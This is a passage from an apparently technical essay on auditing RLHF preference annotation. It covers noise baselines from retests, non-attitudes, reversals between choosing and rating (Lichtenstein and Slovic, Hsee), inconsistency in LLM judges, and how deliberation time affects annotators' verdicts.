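The developer should specify which direction to test before looking at the data, because checking ten unrelated features gives a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result by luck. An even split doesn't rule out divergence, since quick choices could favour longer answers to some kinds of question and shorter answers to others.

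### When the baseline is wrong

Suppose that annotators remember a quarter of their earlier answers and repeat them in the retest. Agreement rises from 68% to 76% for quick choices and from 82% to 86.5% for considered verdicts. This makes the error rates look smaller than they are and lowers the calculated baseline from 26% to 19%. If the annotators don't carry their answers from one method to the other, noise alone would then look like divergence on 11% of pairs. Copying across methods has the opposite effect and hides real divergence, because an annotator who recalls clicking B and wants to seem consistent may write a considered verdict that favours B.

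Gailit and colleagues' annotators recognised some of the texts after four months, including a news story about a house fire, but didn't remember how they had scored them. That is mildly reassuring, though the gap was far longer than three days or a week, and people are more likely to really change their minds over a long gap. An easy precaution is to ask people at the end of the second session which pairs they remember, and check whether agreement is higher on those.

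Pairs also differ in difficulty. Suppose that on the easier half of the sample quick choices are wrong 8% of the time and considered verdicts 5%, while on the harder half the rates are 44% and 16%. Average test–retest agreement is still 68% and 82%, so the formula still gives a baseline of 26%. But noise produces conflicts on 12% of the easy pairs and 46% of the hard ones, an average of 29%. The estimated share of pairs with different stable verdicts therefore drops from 19% to 14%.

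Uneven difficulty can push the true noise rate above the calculated baseline but never below it, so any error it causes exaggerates divergence. It does no harm when difficulty weakens both methods in the same proportion. Uneven difficulty also concentrates conflicts caused by noise among the hard pairs. If those pairs are mostly technical questions, technical questions will seem to cause divergence when they may only cause mistakes.

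The remedy is to calculate separate baselines for easy and hard pairs, which needs more repeats. Asking people how strongly they prefer their chosen answer gives a rough way to sort the pairs and a quick check on whether conflicts come from near-indifference. In the gambling experiment, students who chose the likely win rated the strength of their preference at 3.10 on a four-point scale when their prices later contradicted it and 3.06 when their prices agreed, so these conflicts weren't confined to choices the students hardly cared about.

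Ties can make the baseline for ordinary inconsistency too low or too high. In the memory study, 148 of 821 usable judgments were ties, but all 75 of the repeated comparisons had started with a preference. A baseline from decisive pairs will be too low for a dataset that also contains close calls, so the developer must apply the same rule about ties to the retests and the main comparison. Ties in the repeat session can push the baseline up, because the study counted a comparison as consistent only if the person preferred the same answer again. The 24 failures therefore include any repeats where she called the answers about the same. If 13 of the failures were ties, the other 62 comparisons would show 82% agreement, and the error rate would be 0.10 instead of 0.20. The published table doesn't separate ties from reversals, so the true error rate could be anywhere between those two figures or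 lower.

The simplest design avoids ties by making people pick one answer and then say how strongly they prefer it, with "barely" as the lowest option. When considered verdicts come from ratings, a fine scale prevents most ties.

### Verdicts from people with no preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that an annotator sometimes has no preference to report, contrary to what we have assumed so far. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from research on public opinion, where it describes an answer that someone without an opinion gives to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

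In the PRISM data, the researchers found 44 cases in which the same person gave the same reply, by the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello", a friendly greeting and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences that people had constructed on the spot, 4 as confusion about the task, and 1 as a real preference that hadn't yet settled.

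This is decent evidence that such answers exist but poor evidence of how common they are. The researchers looked only at inconsistent cases, so, as they acknowledge, 25 out of 44 isn't the share of all judgments that express no preference. They also classified each case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable view about such content. All 18 generic exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, which this method almost guarantees. The greeting's different scores may simply reflect the replies it was compared with. PRISM participants scored replies from competing models, so the same greeting could have earned 100 beside weak replies and 10 beside better ones.

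In their second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), people in the US rated how harmful various prompts are. The dataset has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with nearly the same meaning. For three pairs they considered equivalent, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. The 0 is hard to defend, but annotators on average rated the first wording 15 points more harmful, so many evidently saw a difference that the researchers didn't.

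Suppose that annotators have non-attitudes on 20% of the pairs, meaning they have no preference and answer at random under both methods. Those pairs show 50% test–retest agreement and 50% conflict. The other pairs must then be more reliable to keep the overall agreement at 68% and 82%, and the noise baseline is still 26%. But 10 of those 26 points now come from pairs where neither verdict was an error, because the annotator had no preference to misreport. The estimate of divergence now applies only to the 160 pairs with a preference, and 19% of those is 30 pairs instead of 38.

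The baseline fails if people form a preference only when they have time to think. Suppose that on the same 20% of pairs the quick choice is a coin toss, while the considered verdict is as reliable as usual. Noise would then produce conflicts on about 29% of pairs. Whether to call the extra conflicts noise is partly a matter of definition, since the considered verdict reflects a preference that the quick choice does not.

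Habits are harder to detect. An annotator with no view about two greetings might always click the longer one and always give the higher rating to whichever is easier to praise in writing. Her test–retest agreement would be perfect under both methods, and every conflict would count as a stable difference. Divergence therefore shows that two ways of asking reliably produce different labels, but not that the annotator has two preferences, or even one. Offering a "no preference" button on a random part of the sample would show roughly how common this is, because people who would otherwise fall back on a habit could decline to answer.

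Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent annotators in *PluriHarms* flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. They conclude that inconsistency leans towards permissiveness rather than being symmetric noise.

However, the filter measured how much each person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, relative to random sets of prompts that person had rated. It didn't use the near-identical prompts. By that measure, an annotator who rates a harmless question about privacy 10 and a plan for stalking someone 90 is less consistent than one who rates both 85. The filter may well have selected people who judge by topic, and such people could easily be stricter. The flips also came from simulated panels of only five annotators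 with a cutoff at 50, which borderline prompts cross easily. In the appendix, 17 prompts flipped when the panels contained only the more consistent annotators, and 11 flipped when they contained only the less consistent ones.

The 18.6% figure is good evidence that choosing annotators by a consistency score can change what a model learns about harm, but weak evidence that the original labels were wrong. The paper leaves open whether such filtering improves a reward model. A developer who wants to drop annotators after an audit should use exact repeats and check whether the annotators who remain have different preferences from those removed.

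### Finding the cause

The audit so far can show that quick and considered judgments diverge, but not whether time, layout or the demand for reasons caused the divergence. To separate the effects of time and layout, the developer can have annotators judge pairs under four conditions, combining little or ample time with answers shown side by side or one at a time, without giving reasons. A fifth condition can add written reasons to the condition with ample time and answers shown one at a time.

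Suppose that after subtracting noise, the developer gets these estimates of the share of pairs whose stable verdict differs from that of the ordinary quick choice:

| | Side by side | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Short time | (the quick choice) | 15% |
| Long time | 4% | 19% |

In this invented case, the comparison is useful only if "short" means the same thing in both columns. Rating two answers separately takes two decisions, so the developer should fix the total time per pair and use answers short enough to read within it. Each of the four conditions also needs its own retests, because a rushed rating may be less reliable than a rushed choice, and a single baseline would make that difference look like divergence.

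Research on gambles shows that repeated judgments can settle this kind of question. Loomes and Pogrebna (2015), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested whether people really prefer one bet while valuing another more highly. They had people choose repeatedly between bets and sums of money, and inferred from those choices how much each bet was worth to them. With values measured this way, most conflicts between choices and values disappeared, and the rest were small. When the same people stated values directly, the usual conflicts reappeared strongly. Because the repeated choices allowed for random variation, noise couldn't explain the difference, which suggests that asking for a number caused it.

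Cost is the main obstacle to doing the same with chatbot answers. With 200 pairs per condition, each estimate in the table would have a margin of error of about 14 points, too wide to tell 15% from 4% with any confidence. With 1,000 pairs, the margin would be about 6 points, before allowing for uncertainty in the retests. A developer who can't afford all four conditions could start by collecting short, separate ratings and comparing them with the considered verdicts. If the two conflict no more often than noise would produce, a new screen layout may be enough.

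## What changes when answers are compared instead of rated alone

People's comparisons can contradict their separate ratings, even when they make both slowly and carefully. The best-known examples come from Lichtenstein and Slovic's gambling experiments. In one pair of bets, the first offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the bets were worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students asked a higher selling price for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the likely win.

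Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price bets and choose between them in different ways. To price a bet, people start from the amount they could win and lower it to account for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. They have no such starting point when choosing between bets. A second experiment with 49 pairs fits this explanation. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the other bet's, the more people priced the long shot above the other bet (a correlation of 0.55 across pairs), but relative prize size was unrelated to which bet they chose (−0.03). Their choices followed the difference in possible losses (0.82), which had no such effect on prices.

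Haste can't explain the reversals among the 14 men who made every choice and priced every bet three times. They received individual instruction and played for real money. In their final answers, they chose the likely win but priced the long shot higher in 32.1% of cases, and did the opposite in 4.8%. According to an interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic excerpted, one man chose a near-certain 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600 all three times. He priced the near-certain win at 400 each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. His choices and prices each ranked the two bets consistently, but in opposite orders.

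With such prices, he could buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the bet he preferred and sell that one for 400, losing 150 points and ending up with neither bet. The experimenters interviewed 11 participants about their reversals and explained this trap to those who resisted changing their answers. Nine of the 11 changed at least one answer, and two insisted that their original answers were what they really felt. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

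Someone pricing a bet, unlike someone choosing between two, sees one option at a time and has to answer with a number. One participant said his view of the long shot had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something". Other experiments have changed one of these two conditions while keeping the other fixed.

### Answering with a number

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, compared choice with matching, a task in which people see two options with one value missing and fill in the value that would make them equally attractive. Suppose one flat is 20 minutes from work and costs $1,500 a month, and another is 45 minutes away. A tenant says the distant flat would be equally attractive at $1,300. If the landlord then offers it at $1,200, her figure implies she should take it. But if she cares most about the commute, she may well choose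 the nearer flat anyway.

Psychologists call this the prominence effect: the most important attribute carries more weight when people choose than when they match. One explanation, which could be called strategy compatibility, is that people can choose by asking which option is better on the most important attribute, while matching forces them to decide how much of one attribute is worth how much of another. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* supports this explanation with further tasks. In that research, ratings fell between choices and matching. Judgments of how strongly people preferred one option behaved like choices, so adding "slightly better" and "much better" to an annotator's buttons probably doesn't turn a choice into a rating.

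### Seeing one option at a time

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, kept the kind of answer fixed and changed what people could see. He asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and to say how much they would pay. Some students saw only one dictionary, and others saw both. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, gives the average prices:

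| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen side by side | $19 | $27 |

The $4 difference between the groups who saw a single dictionary could be chance (p = 0.1), but the change between the two rows is much too large to be chance (p < 0.001). Since each group contained different people, the experiment doesn't show how many individuals would reverse their verdicts.

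Hsee argues that most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. People who see one dictionary therefore rely mostly on the cover, while people who see both learn that one has twice as many entries as the other. He then tested this by asking 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in an unfamiliar language. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. The students who saw only one candidate rated how well they could judge each figure on a four-point scale, averaging 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programs. As predicted, they offered more to the candidate with high grades, while students who saw both leaned towards the experienced one.

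Rating options alone can even favour the one with fewer good parts. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one of two dinner sets judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with 31 intact pieces, including the same 24, plus a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Similarly, a long chatbot answer might include everything in a short one, plus more correct detail and one harmless mistake. An annotator who rates each answer separately may take off more for the mistake than she adds for the detail. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many other studies in which preferences changed between joint and separate evaluation.

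### Two answers about a loan

Suppose a user asks what it would cost to borrow $10,000 at 6% and repay it monthly over five years. One answer is accurate but puts the repayment formula, the monthly payment of $193.33 and the total interest of about $1,600 in one dense paragraph. The other explains everything in plain words and gives the right monthly payment, but wrongly gives the total interest as $1,900.

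A simple model of the annotator's judgment is a weighted average:

value = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × readability

Suppose the dense answer deserves 5 for accuracy and 2 for readability, and the readable answer deserves 3 and 5. If accuracy has weight w and readability has weight 1 − w, the dense answer scores higher when w is above 0.6.

The prominence effect changes w. If the annotator cares most about accuracy, she might give it a weight of 0.7 when choosing, and the dense answer wins by 4.1 to 3.6. When she scores each answer, the weight might drop to 0.5, and the readable one wins by 4.0 to 3.5.

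Hsee's mechanism can reverse the result without any change in w. Suppose the weight is 0.7 in both formats. When she reads each answer alone, its total ($1,600 or $1,900) looks plausible, so she gives it 4 for accuracy, and the readable answer wins 4.3 to 3.4. When she reads them together, she sees that the totals disagree, so she multiplies $193.33 by 60, subtracts $10,000, and finds that the dense answer is right. The dense answer now wins 4.1 to 3.6.

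In this case both mechanisms help the accurate answer when the two are compared, but a different annotator could produce the opposite result. Someone who used to work in a bank might notice the $1,900 immediately but miss how dense the first answer is, since a heavy paragraph can seem normal for a question about loans until a plain explanation appears beside it. If she gives both answers 4 for readability when she sees them alone, and weights the two qualities equally, the dense answer wins by 4.5 to 3.5 in isolation and loses by 3.5 to 4.0 side by side. The prominence effect would also favour the readable answer if she cared most about whether a beginner could understand it.

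The two mechanisms can also work against each other. If accuracy is hard to judge from one answer alone but readability matters most to the annotator, seeing both answers helps the dense one, while having to choose helps the readable one. A comparison also exposes a mistake only when the other answer contradicts it. If the dense answer had left out the total interest, the readable answer's figure of $1,900 would have looked as plausible in the comparison as it did alone.

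Bansal and colleagues write in their summary that raters gave higher scores to denser answers while choosers preferred accuracy, but one of their detailed examples shows the opposite. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, and neither answer contained a blank. The shorter answer followed some of the instructions, while the longer one told a little story about two people sharing an orange and ignored the word limit. Three raters gave the shorter one 4, 4 and 5, and three others gave the longer one 2, 1 and 2. Yet two of three choosers picked the longer one, and one of them called the shorter one "kind of boring in comparison". Although this is only one example, it fits Hsee's account well. Raters could use the instructions to spot the faults in each answer alone, but an answer is only boring compared with something livelier.

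### Ratings and choices of written arguments

A much larger study of short arguments found that ratings predict choices fairly well when the ratings differ widely. For *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), Toledo, Gretz and colleagues at IBM collected about 6,300 arguments on topics such as flu vaccination and online shopping. For each argument, 15 to 17 people said whether they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech, and its score was the share who said yes. Separately, annotators compared 14,000 pairs of arguments and picked the one they thought most people would prefer.

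The higher-scored argument won 75% of the direct comparisons, and 84.3% of those where the scores differed by more than 0.5. The researchers excluded pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.2, so agreement on randomly chosen pairs would probably be lower. These figures also describe crowd verdicts, so they don't show how often one person's rating contradicts their own choice.

Much of the 25% disagreement could be noise in the scores. After the researchers removed unreliable annotators, each score was based on about 11 answers. If 70% of people would recommend an argument, a score from 11 of them has a standard error of about 0.14, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.19. A gap of 0.2 is therefore weak evidence that one argument is better. But noise should rarely reverse a gap above 0.5, so the 15.7% of those pairs on which the two tasks disagreed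 are better evidence that the tasks favoured different arguments.

Even that doesn't isolate the effect of seeing two arguments together, because the questions differed. A persuasive argument with a bad typo might win a comparison even though few people would recommend using it as written.

### Whether comparing is more reliable

Annotators in the IBM study agreed much more when they compared arguments than when they judged them singly, with an average kappa of 0.42 against 0.10. When Toledo and colleagues had new annotators repeat 500 of the comparisons a few months later, the share who chose a given argument correlated at 0.81 with the original share. For single arguments, the scores from two halves of the original annotators correlated at only 0.53. This contrast somewhat overstates the advantage of comparing, because the researchers had removed close calls from the pairs, and the 500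 repeated pairs came from a set on which at least 70% of annotators had agreed the first time.

The 2026 painting study by Zhao and colleagues is a fairer test, because the same experts judged the same works in both formats. The researchers measured how well the experts' rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for choices in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and aesthetic quality. The difference tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception. Each expert compared a painting with about 24 others but rated it only once for each quality, and the extra judgments alone would make the rankings from choices steadier. The researchers report that choices kept their advantage after they equalised the number of judgments.

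Ratings were still needed to put the paintings on a meaningful scale. Choices can show that one painting is better than another, but not whether both are good or both are terrible. Zhao and colleagues therefore anchored the 1–5 scale with paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on. With these anchors, two methods of turning choices into scores gave nearly identical results. Without them, the average error rose from 0.157 to 0.282.

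Comparing answers may not always be better than rating them separately. People can see a painting's qualities at a glance, but they may have to read to the fourth paragraph of a chatbot's answer to find a mistake. In the study closest to RLHF annotation, Dsouza and Kovatchev found that choices and separate ratings were about equally reliable. Annotators may also agree more in one format because it brings out a bias they share.

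### Language models that contradict their own scores

Developers often use language models instead of people to judge answers, and these models' scores can also conflict with their pairwise choices. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had models score answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. They ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the order changed the result. GPT-4o's scores and choices conflicted on 27.95% of pairs, and Llama-3.1-70B's on 23.32%. These figures include pairs that tied in only one format, so the share where the two formats favored opposite answers must be lower. Both models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current judges.

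The coarse scale caused some of the conflicts. When Wang and colleagues used a 100-point scale and averaged over all the scores the model might have given, the conflict rate fell by about a fifth for GPT-4o, to 22.60%, and by just over a third for Llama, to 14.89%. Some of the remaining conflicts may come from tied comparisons, since two answers rarely get the same score on such a fine scale.

More reasoning didn't help in the one case Wang and colleagues tested. A small Llama model trained to reason at length before answering had a conflict rate of 58.75%, compared with 29.73% for an ordinary model of the same size. They suspect that training on mathematics had damaged the model's ability to judge, so the result can't show what extra reasoning would do for a better judge, let alone a person.

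The models' comparisons also violated transitivity, both in strict preferences and in ties. For example, a judge might call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. GPT-4o produced at least one violation in 24.33% of sets of five answers, and Llama-3.1-70B in 15.22%. Most of the violations involved ties. Separate scores can't produce these contradictions, because any three numbers have a consistent order, but the scores can still be wrong.

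*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes two measures of this kind of inconsistency. The first is how much a judge's verdict changes when the two answers swap places. The second is the smallest number of choices that would have to change to make the ranking consistent, so preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A counts as one. A developer could apply both to human annotators without knowing which answers are best.

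Random labeling errors alone probably can't explain why ratings and choices disagree. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, then had each pick the best of 64 answers to each of 553 prompts. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the picks against a reference model's answers. When it scored answers separately, the rating-trained model's picks won 47.7% of the time and the choice-trained model's won 42.0%. When it compared answers directly, the rating-trained model's picks won 43.9% of the time and the choice-trained model's won 47.3%. Each percentage has a margin of error of about four points, but random labeling errors wouldn't systematically favor each reward model when answers are judged in the format it was trained on.

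### Recognising a format effect in an audit

If annotators' choices between answers still disagree with their ratings of single answers when they have the same time for both, the format causes at least part of the difference. The crossed audit described earlier tests this directly, because the developer assigns the times. Old records of verdicts that happened to take equally long can't replace this test, because annotators usually spend longer on difficult pairs. A choice and a rating that took the same time may therefore come from pairs of very different difficulty.

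A further condition, in which annotators score both answers side by side, can separate the effect of seeing the alternative from the effect of having to give a number. If these scores favour the same answers as the choices do, the difference between choices and isolated ratings probably comes from seeing the alternative. If they match the isolated ratings instead, having to give a number is the more likely cause. Bansal and colleagues collected side-by-side scores for 500 comparisons, and on 58% of them these scores implied a different verdict from separate scores. They counted ties as mismatches and had no retests, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement came from seeing both answers.

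It is also worth asking the annotator a question Hsee asked his students. After rating each answer alone, she would say on a four-point scale how well she could tell whether it was accurate. Suppose that conflicts are most common where she had little idea, and that comparison mostly helps the accurate answer on those pairs. The developer could then give raters a short list of checked facts, such as the correct total interest on the loan, and see whether conflicts become rarer.

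## What changes when people have more time

People who get more time usually keep their first answer, and some of those who change it replace a right answer with a wrong one. Yet people generally trust slow judgments more than quick ones. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, a series of experiments from 2025, found this preference consistently in its first nine studies, and language models share it. A developer with the same preference will side with the considered verdict in every conflict, including those where the quick choice was right.

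### A first answer and a free revision

Comparing quick people with slow ones can't isolate the effect of time, because the two groups may also differ in ability or effort. Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook (2011) used a two-response experiment, in which the same people answer each reasoning problem twice. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, then saw the problem again and took as long as they liked over a final answer. They spent little time on the second answer and hardly ever changed the first. But the experiment relied only on instructions to make the first answer quick, so some participants may have worked out the problem before giving it.

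In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) made it much harder for participants to deliberate before their first answer. In one type of problem, a thousand people attend an event, five of them boxers and the rest IT technicians, and participants judged whether a strong attendee was more likely to be a boxer or a technician. "Strong" suggests a boxer, but there are 199 technicians for every boxer. In the other type, participants judged whether a conclusion followed logically. Some conclusions were true but didn't follow, as in "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers".

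The researchers ran four experiments with 419 people. In one, participants were only told to answer at once. In another, they had three seconds, roughly the time a separate group needed just to read a problem and click. In a third, they had to remember a pattern of four dots while answering, which uses working memory that deliberate reasoning needs. The fourth combined the deadline with the dots, and participants had to remember the pattern until they had also given their final answer.

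These are the results for problems where intuition and logic point to different answers, averaged over the four experiments:

| First answer, then final answer | Boxer problems | Logical arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

People changed their answer on only 13% of the boxer problems and 10% of the arguments. Accuracy rose from 33% to 40% on the boxer problems and from 46% to 48% on the arguments. When the final answer was right, the first answer had usually been right too (75% of the time for the boxer problems and 88% for the arguments). About a quarter of the changes on the boxer problems, and more than a third of those on the arguments, replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

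The deadline and the dots didn't reduce the share of answers that were right both times, so these people probably hadn't been reasoning slowly before their first answer. They weren't guessing either, since on versions of the problems where intuition and logic agreed, they were right both times on 91% of the boxer problems and 73% of the arguments. A quick choice can therefore be a sound judgment, and when a considered verdict agrees with it, the extra time may have made no difference.

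About half of all answers were wrong both times, even though nobody had to hurry the second one. An annotator with unlimited time may click the same answer again. A minimum time is one way to prevent this. In one of the 2025 experiments on deliberation, some participants had to reflect for at least 20 seconds before they could respond, but they may not have used all of that time to think.

People who later changed their answer had been less sure of it at first, by about 15 points on a 100-point scale. They also took longer to give the second answer. Their lower initial confidence fits the repeated ChatGPT comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people were less consistent about slight preferences than strong ones.

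Unlike most of these problems, many choices between chatbot answers have no right answer. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reports the same pattern for moral dilemmas and for decisions about sharing money. For example, people who after reflection accept sacrificing one person to save five have typically accepted it in their first answer. This is some reason to expect that annotators will often keep their first choices on matters of taste, though nobody in those experiments was comparing long pieces of text.

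### When a time limit costs accuracy

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, used the two-response design for a task closer to annotation. Participants saw 16 political headlines from social media, half of them true, and said whether each accurately described something that had happened. They first answered within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of five dots, then answered again with no time limit and no pattern to remember.

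After reflection, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. The published coefficient for the drop in belief in false headlines is −0.38 in log odds, which would lower a starting share of 30% to about 23%. This is good evidence that extra time can correct mistakes, since the same people judged the same headlines and nobody gave them new facts in between.

However, extra time didn't make people less partisan. They were more inclined to believe headlines that suited their own party, by the same margin in their first and final answers. Similarly, annotators given more time could correct factual mistakes but keep other biases, such as a preference for confident answers.

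Another group judged each headline only once, with no constraints. When headlines were politically neutral or went against their own politics, these people told true from false better than those who revised a quick answer. Committing to a first answer seems to have made some people's final judgments less accurate. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* compares ways of making people think quickly or slowly. In its two-response conditions, final answers contained fewer errors than first answers, but no fewer than an ordinary control group's answers, and in one version more. So a developer who asks for a quick choice and then immediately for a considered verdict may undercount conflicts between the two, and may also get worse considered verdicts.

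People also do worse on many other reasoning tasks when they hurry. De Neys reports that Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) tested people on a wide range of classic problems and found that limiting deliberation lowered accuracy from 62% to 52%. The drop is substantial, but most of the correct answers remained.

In crowdsourcing experiments on search results, workers read a document and judge whether it is relevant to a query. These experiments have found that time limits reduce the quality of judgments little or not at all. *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) compared judgments made under several kinds of time limit with judgments made without one, and measured quality by agreement with editors' verdicts. Time limits improved quality overall, and workers made the best judgments when they had 25 to 30 seconds per document. Perhaps time limits keep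 paid workers' attention on the task.

*Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019) tested time limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds with 60 participants. Even the 15-second limit made judging faster without a significant loss of quality, although a study of that size could easily miss a small loss. Short summaries of the documents saved as much time as the tighter limits, and participants liked summaries with a 60-second limit best.

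These tasks probably differ in whether a worker can skip a step and still have a plausible answer. Someone can often tell from a quick skim that a document is about the wrong subject, but she has to stop and consider the numbers to notice that a strong stranger is probably a technician. If the same holds for chatbot answers, a time limit should do the most harm when an annotator has to check a date, follow a calculation or trace a program, and the least when the answers differ mainly in tone. No experiment on RLHF annotation seems to have tested this.

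Chatbot answers are also much longer than headlines. Bago and colleagues chose seven seconds because that was the average time people needed to read a headline, so most participants could judge the whole text, if only briefly. At 240 words a minute, two answers of 300 words each take two and a half minutes to read. An annotator who chooses between them after ten seconds has judged their opening lines and layout. If she changes her mind later, it may be because she has read the rest.

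A developer who wants to test the effect of thinking time should measure reading time first. A separate group can read the answers without judging them, as in Bago and De Neys's experiments, and the developer can set the deadline at that group's average reading time. Otherwise, a short deadline tests how people judge text they haven't finished reading.

Shorter sessions also let a developer buy more labels. Suppose that a considered verdict is right 80% of the time and costs as much as three quick choices, each right 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority of three quick choices is right 78% of the time, so the longer session adds little. If haste leads all three annotators to make the same errors, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and the considered verdict is worth the money.

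### Slow choices and careful choices

Ordinary annotation records usually show how long people took, not how long they were allowed. People may take longer because they are reflecting or because they find two options hard to separate. Evans, Dillon and Rand studied this in *Fast But Not Intuitive, Slow But Not Reflective* (2015), using games where people decide how much money to share. They report that people who gave an intermediate amount took longer than those who gave almost everything or almost nothing. Making people feel more torn between the options also slowed them down. Encouraging them to rely on intuition changed how much they gave but not how torn they felt, so the researchers concluded that response time is not a direct measure of reflection.

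The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists commonly use for quick decisions, shows why. In this model, an annotator choosing between A and B keeps a running total of evidence that starts at zero. Evidence for A raises the total, and evidence for B lowers it. The total rises at an average rate v, called the drift, but also fluctuates at random. She picks A if the total reaches an upper boundary a, and B if it reaches −a.

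The drift reflects how strongly she prefers A, and the boundary reflects how much evidence she wants before deciding. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the formulas for a version in which the random fluctuations have a standard size:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av)

When v is zero, she picks A half the time and takes a² on average to decide. Three cases show how the two quantities combine. Times are in the model's units, and one unit could be any number of seconds.

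| Case | Boundary a | Drift v | Chooses the answer she prefers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pair, normal caution | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Close pair, normal caution | 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| Close pair, extra caution | 2 | 0.2 | 69% | 3.8 |

The annotator is about 30% slower and much less reliable on the close pair than on the clear one. When she becomes more cautious about the close pair, she takes nearly four times as long and becomes more reliable. A slow choice can therefore mean that the pair is close or that the annotator is careful. In a dataset where the pairs vary a lot in closeness but the annotators are similarly cautious, the slowest labels will be the least reliable. Deleting the fastest labels from such a dataset as careless would mostly remove clear cases.

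Her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with a score difference of 2av. For the close pair, this difference is 0.4 with normal caution and 0.8 with extra caution. Her preference is equally strong in both cases, but a reward model fitted only to her choices would have twice the score difference when she is more cautious. We can estimate only the product of caution and preference strength from choices alone. Response times can help separate the two, and some training methods use them for this.

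"Reliable" here means she picks the answer she already leans towards, whether or not it is the better one. In this model, more caution makes her pick that answer more often but never changes which answer she leans towards. Suppose she makes her quick choice on the close pair with normal caution and her considered verdict with extra caution. If the two are independent, they conflict 46% of the time, and every conflict is noise. A lasting reversal requires a drift that changes direction. In the Suez case, B's fluent prose could push the evidence towards B for the first few seconds, and the date could push the evidence towards A once she checks it.

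The formulas leave out the time an annotator spends taking in the options. The 2024 paper assumes that this time is the same for every pair a given person sees. In its simulations, not knowing this amount made a negligible difference. The assumption is reasonable for choices between two snacks, but not for chatbot answers, where one pair may take ten seconds to read and another three minutes. Much of the variation in an annotator's recorded times may just reflect the length of the answers.

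De Neys adds that dual-process theories give no threshold in seconds beyond which a person must be deliberating. A rule such as "anything over 30 seconds is a considered verdict" therefore has no basis in psychology.

### More thought or more information

Someone who returns to an answer two days later may have thought about it more, but she may also have learned something since. To study such second looks in everyday chatbot use, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (*Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, 2026) built BITE, a browser extension that asked people to rate a conversation just after it ended. If an email on a similar subject later appeared in the user's Gmail, BITE showed the conversation again and asked for new ratings.

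Eight people used the tool for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. More than two thirds of all the conversations captured were about homework. Trust ratings changed in 40 of the 71 cases and fell in 32 of those (p = .045). Accuracy ratings fell in 20 of the 23 cases where they changed, and clarity ratings fell in all 29, but trust was the only one of the five qualities with a statistically significant change.

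The published p-value for clarity is .068, even though all 29 changes in clarity were falls. If the changes were independent, that result would be very unlikely to arise by chance, and the 32 falls among the 40 trust changes would give a p-value of about 0.0002. The test probably compared people instead of conversations, which is safer because one disillusioned student could account for a dozen falls. The test's usual approximation gives .068 when just four people all move in the same direction.

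Eight people are enough to show that such revisions happen and to suggest reasons for them, but too few to show how common they are among chatbot users, let alone among annotators. Even the result for trust is weak, because five independent tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below .05 by luck.

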